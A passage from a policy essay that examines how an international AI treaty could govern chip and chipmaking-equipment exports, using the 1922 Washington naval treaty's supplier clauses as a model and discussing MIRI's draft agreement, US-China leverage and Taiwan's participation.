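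These numbers are invented, but export controls have helped Chinese toolmakers win customers, and a treaty is unlikely to make those customers switch back completely. China wanted its own chip industry before 2019 and would have supported it anyway, so the controls are not the only cause.

Supporters of controls can answer that withholding chips gives them something to bargain with. A country that already gets all the chips it wants has little reason to admit inspectors in return for more. MIRI's draft uses this incentive, since only members could buy AI chips or make them without risking action by the coalition. In 2025 China obtained concessions on chips from the United States after restricting rare earths, so both governments have at least been willing to trade access to products they control.

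This works only if the denying government is willing to end the denial. Dodge and Hochberg recommend that the United States keep its controls whatever China does. If Chinese leaders believe it will, they have no reason to make concessions. The offer also loses value as China's own chips improve, so the United States should make it fairly early. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran 2026) concludes that H200 sales would help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term. In return for allowing those sales, Trump could have asked for monitoring of the data centers where the chips would go, instead of a quarter of the proceeds.

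What the United States offers matters as much as when it makes the offer. Chips go out of date much sooner than lithography machines, so a supplier that has already sold chips can still put pressure on the buyer by refusing to sell replacements. Offering finished chips for monitored data centers would therefore preserve more leverage than offering EUV machines. China may dislike an offer of chips for the same reason. Its officials might decide, as they seemed to with the H20, that weaker Chinese chips are safer than better ones from a supplier that could stop selling.

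A failed agreement could also leave the world worse off than before. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that chips may pile up during an ineffective pause and make AI progress faster and more dangerous once the pause ends. The production cap in MIRI's draft would reduce this risk, but chipmakers and their governments would probably resist it because chip plants, unlike armor plants after 1922, would still have plenty of commercial orders.

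### What a supplier clause for chips would say

A chip agreement modeled on the Washington Treaty's supplier clauses would have to cover manufacturing equipment as well as chips, or outsiders could buy the equipment and make their own. The table adapts each naval rule to chips and adds one for equipment. The last column lists the governments whose cooperation would matter most.

| Naval rule | Version for chips | Governments |
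|---|---|---|
| Ships built for outsiders must stay within the treaty's size limits | Members may not sell or rent an outsider more computing power than they may use unmonitored themselves | United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea |
| Members must report ships they build for outsiders | Members must report the serial numbers, buyer and destination of all AI chips they sell | United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea |
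| Members at war may not take over ships they are building for others | Members may not take over chips in their territory that belong to other countries or await delivery to them | United States, China, Taiwan |
| Members may not transfer warships to foreign navies | Members may not pass used chips to outsiders | Every member with large data centers |
| None | Members may not sell outsiders chipmaking machines, parts, servicing or design software without the coalition's consent | Netherlands, Germany, Japan, United States, China |

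MIRI's draft already contains much of this, except the rule against seizing other countries' chips. That rule would matter if a member suddenly left the agreement, because the country might host large foreign-owned data centers and could seize them even faster than Britain seized the two Ottoman battleships in 1914. The draft is also looser than the table on rented computing, since it would let outsiders rent chips in member countries under monitoring, although the coalition could later forbid this.

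Seven governments would probably have to take part: the United States, China, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. That is only two more than the number that signed the Washington Treaty, but the bargain would be less even. The five naval powers each limited their own fleets and could see what the others were giving up. The Netherlands would mainly give up ASML's sales so that the United States and China could limit each other's AI. Under MIRI's draft, it would also have no seat at first on the council that decided which machines ASML could sell, although the council could later admit countries with particular influence over AI.

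Taiwan would be the hardest to include, because China considers Taiwan part of its territory and would object to Taiwan signing as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Taiwan would have to concede more under the chip agreement, because China would have a veto over the body that monitored TSMC's plants.
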